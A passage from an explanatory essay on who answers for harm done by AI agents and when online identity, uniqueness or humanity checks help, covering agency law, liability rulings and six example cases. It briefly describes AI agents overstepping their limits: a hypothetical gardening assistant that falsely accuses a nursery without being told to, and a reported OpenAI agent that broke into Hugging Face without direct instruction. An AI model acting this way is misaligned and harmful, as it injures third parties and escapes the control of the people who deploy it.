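The forum could require a deposit along with the credential and fine her without learning who she is. A $100 deposit would discourage rudeness, but it would not compensate the nursery. Cloudflare's claim that no system can be decentralised, anonymous and accountable at once is therefore more convincing when accountability means paying damages than when it means being banned.

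A ban also would not stop an operator who had rented Dana's credential, and other members cannot tell from the credential whether she or an agent wrote a post.

### When an agent exceeds its instructions

The nursery needs a defendant to recover its $40,000. In the harder version of the case, nobody intended any harm. Dana allowed an AI assistant from the company Fernhelp to answer questions about plant pests, and the assistant generated the false accusation without being told to.

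Lawyers often begin with the law of agency, which long predates software. As *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) explains, it covers relationships in which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act subject to the principal's control. Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* (2026), a law firm's guide to the American rules, describes three ways in which an agent's act can bind the principal:

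- **Actual authority.** The principal permitted the act, expressly or by implication.
- **Apparent authority.** The principal's own conduct led outsiders to reasonably believe that the agent had permission.
- **Ratification.** The principal learned the important facts afterwards and approved the act or accepted its benefits.

A human agent who exceeds their authority can also be personally liable. Software cannot share that liability because, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* points out, it cannot pay damages or appear in court. The loss has to fall on the user, a supplier or the victim.

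It can also be hard to say what an AI agent's instructions were. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail site within a few months, but doesn't say which sites it may use, when it should ask for consent or whether it may hire others. Kolt warns that the usual controls on agents, such as incentives and monitoring, might not work on software that makes decisions at great speed and scale and in ways people cannot interpret.

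Apparent authority is most useful to people who relied on what an agent told them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information its chatbot gave a passenger. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", according to JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*. Syracuse Journal of Science and Technology Law's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that customers can reasonably trust a chatbot that a company presents under its own brand as official customer service.

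Dana therefore has a reason to publish the limits of her assistant's delegation token. If the forum shows that the assistant may only answer questions about pests, a member who accepts its offer to sell Dana's greenhouse will struggle to argue that the offer looked authorised. The nursery, by contrast, did not rely on the accusation, so it would more naturally claim for negligence or defamation.

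In California, Dana and Fernhelp could not defend themselves by arguing that the agent caused the harm autonomously, because section 1714.46 of the Civil Code denies that defense to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system. The law does not make anyone automatically liable, so Dana could still argue that she had no reason to expect a gardening assistant to libel a business. Rathbun's operator would have a weaker version of that argument because, as DiResta reports, the agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God".

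An American appeals court recently placed responsibility on the user of an AI assistant under the federal law against computer intrusion. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose assistant shops on Amazon for its users. In March 2026 a district court barred the assistant from helping Amazon customers, reasoning that a user's consent did not replace Amazon's permission, according to Harvard's JOLT Digest. The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer, which the court took to mean a person, in this case the user.

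*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's description of Perplexity's assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges limited their ruling to the statute at issue and a similar California law, and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, such as a claim for damages. They also noted that Amazon could still control its users through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, whose comments follow McCarthy's, asks whether Amazon might now pursue those users.

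The position in England and Wales is easier to apply to the nursery. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that on 7 July 2026 a panel of legal experts published its final statement on harm that AI causes without anyone intending it. The statement does not bind the courts. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the panel's conclusion that a developer, a deployer or both are "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

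According to Burges Salmon's summary of the statement, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, a careless user and the developer of a narrowly targeted application are both likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. The developer of a general-purpose model is usually not liable if the use was unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. The nursery's strongest claim would therefore be against Fernhelp, which built an assistant for gardeners. Its claim against Dana would depend on how carefully she supervised the assistant, and a claim against the company that supplied the underlying model would probably fail.

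Liability depends heavily on what a court considers foreseeable. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* discusses the statement alongside an incident that came to light the same month, in which an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face without direct human instruction. Each such incident makes it harder for the next defendant to argue that such behavior was unforeseeable.

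### A defendant within reach

These rules can help only if the victim can find somebody to sue. Shambaugh wrote, in a passage DiResta quotes, that whoever deploys an agent is responsible in theory, but in practice "finding out whose computer it's running on is impossible". Verifying the agent's principal solves this problem by identifying who is responsible.

Knowing the principal's name does not guarantee payment. The principal may live in a country whose courts will not enforce the judgment, or may have no money. If Fernhelp turned out to be a company with $500 in the bank, the nursery's $40,000 judgment would be worth at most $500, before legal costs. A $2,000 deposit with the forum would cover more of the loss without a lawsuit. A forum that admits agents from unknown companies might ask for a deposit or proof of insurance as well as a name.

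By contrast, a large, established firm's name is worth far more to a victim than any deposit a forum could demand, because the firm has assets a court can reach and customers it wants to keep.

### Six cases

Different online activities depend on different parts of accountability, and some depend more on counting than on accountability. DiResta suggests that high-stakes services may need high-assurance credentials, civic systems may need uniqueness, and dealings through agents may need clear delegation, while much of the internet should stay open to unverified people. Six cases show how this might work:

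| Case | Is an identity check useful? | Is a uniqueness check useful? | Is a humanity check useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code from an AI agent | Yes, because someone should answer for damage | Somewhat, to limit floods of contributions | No, because the project already knows it is software |
| Product reviews | Rarely, since readers do not need names | Yes, because one person should not count as 500 customers | Only slightly, because people also write fake reviews |
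| Public comment docket | For people who claim to represent an organisation | Yes, if officials count the comments | Only slightly, because one person can submit thousands |
| Forum vote | No, if the forum can recognise its members by pseudonym | Yes, because each member should have one vote | Yes, when people vote, to discourage lending accounts |
| Video call from a supposed executive | Yes, because the employee needs to know it is the real one | No | No, because fraudsters are human |
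| Anonymous dissident | No, because it could endanger her | Only if she chooses to offer it | Only if she chooses to offer it |

The matplotlib project wanted a human who understood each code change. A reviewer can check this by asking the contributor questions, but an iris scan would not show it. The project might also want protection from harmful code. Demanding legal names from everyone would drive away contributors who prefer pseudonyms, so the project could instead let each new contributor choose between naming a principal, leaving a deposit and starting with small changes to build a record. The same rule would cover people and agents, so the project would not have to tell them apart. It would still have to review the code carefully, because agents can build records with little effort.

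A shop can accept reviews only from buyers, but a dishonest seller can buy its own goods. Buying a $15 phone case 500 times would cost $7,500, most of which would return to the seller. If the shop kept a 15% commission, the seller would lose $1,125 plus postage. A limit of one review per person would also force the seller to find 500 people. Readers would gain little from knowing the reviewers' names.

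Officials read public comments both for arguments and as a rough measure of opinion. A strong argument is equally useful whether a person, a company or an AI wrote it. Officials could read every comment but count only those that come with a credential. People without credentials could still influence the decision, and a flood of bot comments would not change the count. Officials would still need some way to group repetitive comments so that they could find the good arguments.

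A forum vote does not need a perfect guarantee that each person votes only once if the margin is large enough. If the forum accepts credentials from three issuers, some members may vote three times. A result of 400 to 100 would stand even if everyone on the winning side, and nobody else, had voted three times, because about 133 people would still outnumber 100. The same pattern of voting would overturn a result of 260 to 240.

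Some online organisations avoid the problem of extra accounts by giving votes to tokens instead of people. Splitting 1,000 tokens among 1,000 accounts then brings no extra votes, but rich members have more say. Splitting can also make ownership look more equal than it is. Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* that many popular measures of inequality, including the Gini coefficient, are vulnerable to people who hold several identities.

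In the Arup fraud, even proof that the finance chief was on the call would not have shown that one executive was allowed to order the payment alone. A company can check both identity and authority by requiring an approval signed with a key that the executive controls and a second approval from someone else. Under such a system, a clearly labelled AI agent authorized to approve payments up to $1,000 could be safer to obey than a familiar face on a video call.

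For a dissident, each part of accountability is a danger. A lasting identifier lets the police connect her posts, a sanction that reaches her may be prison, and barriers to starting again keep her from abandoning a name the police have discovered. DiResta notes that an activist under an authoritarian government may want to prove she is human without revealing who she is. She should be free to do so, but a site that required proof of humanity would make her depend on an issuer her government might control.

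Forcing a writer to identify herself might not make the discussion more truthful. *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies* argues that identification can make misinformation worse in a polarised society. To show readers that the same author wrote two posts, she can sign both with a key that is not linked to her name, and discard the key if it becomes dangerous to keep.

If a site lets a dissident post without verification, her government can create a thousand fake dissidents there just as easily. The site can limit the damage by letting unverified accounts publish but leaving them out of polls, follower counts and lists of popular topics. Readers could then consider what she says without treating the number of accounts repeating it as evidence of public support.
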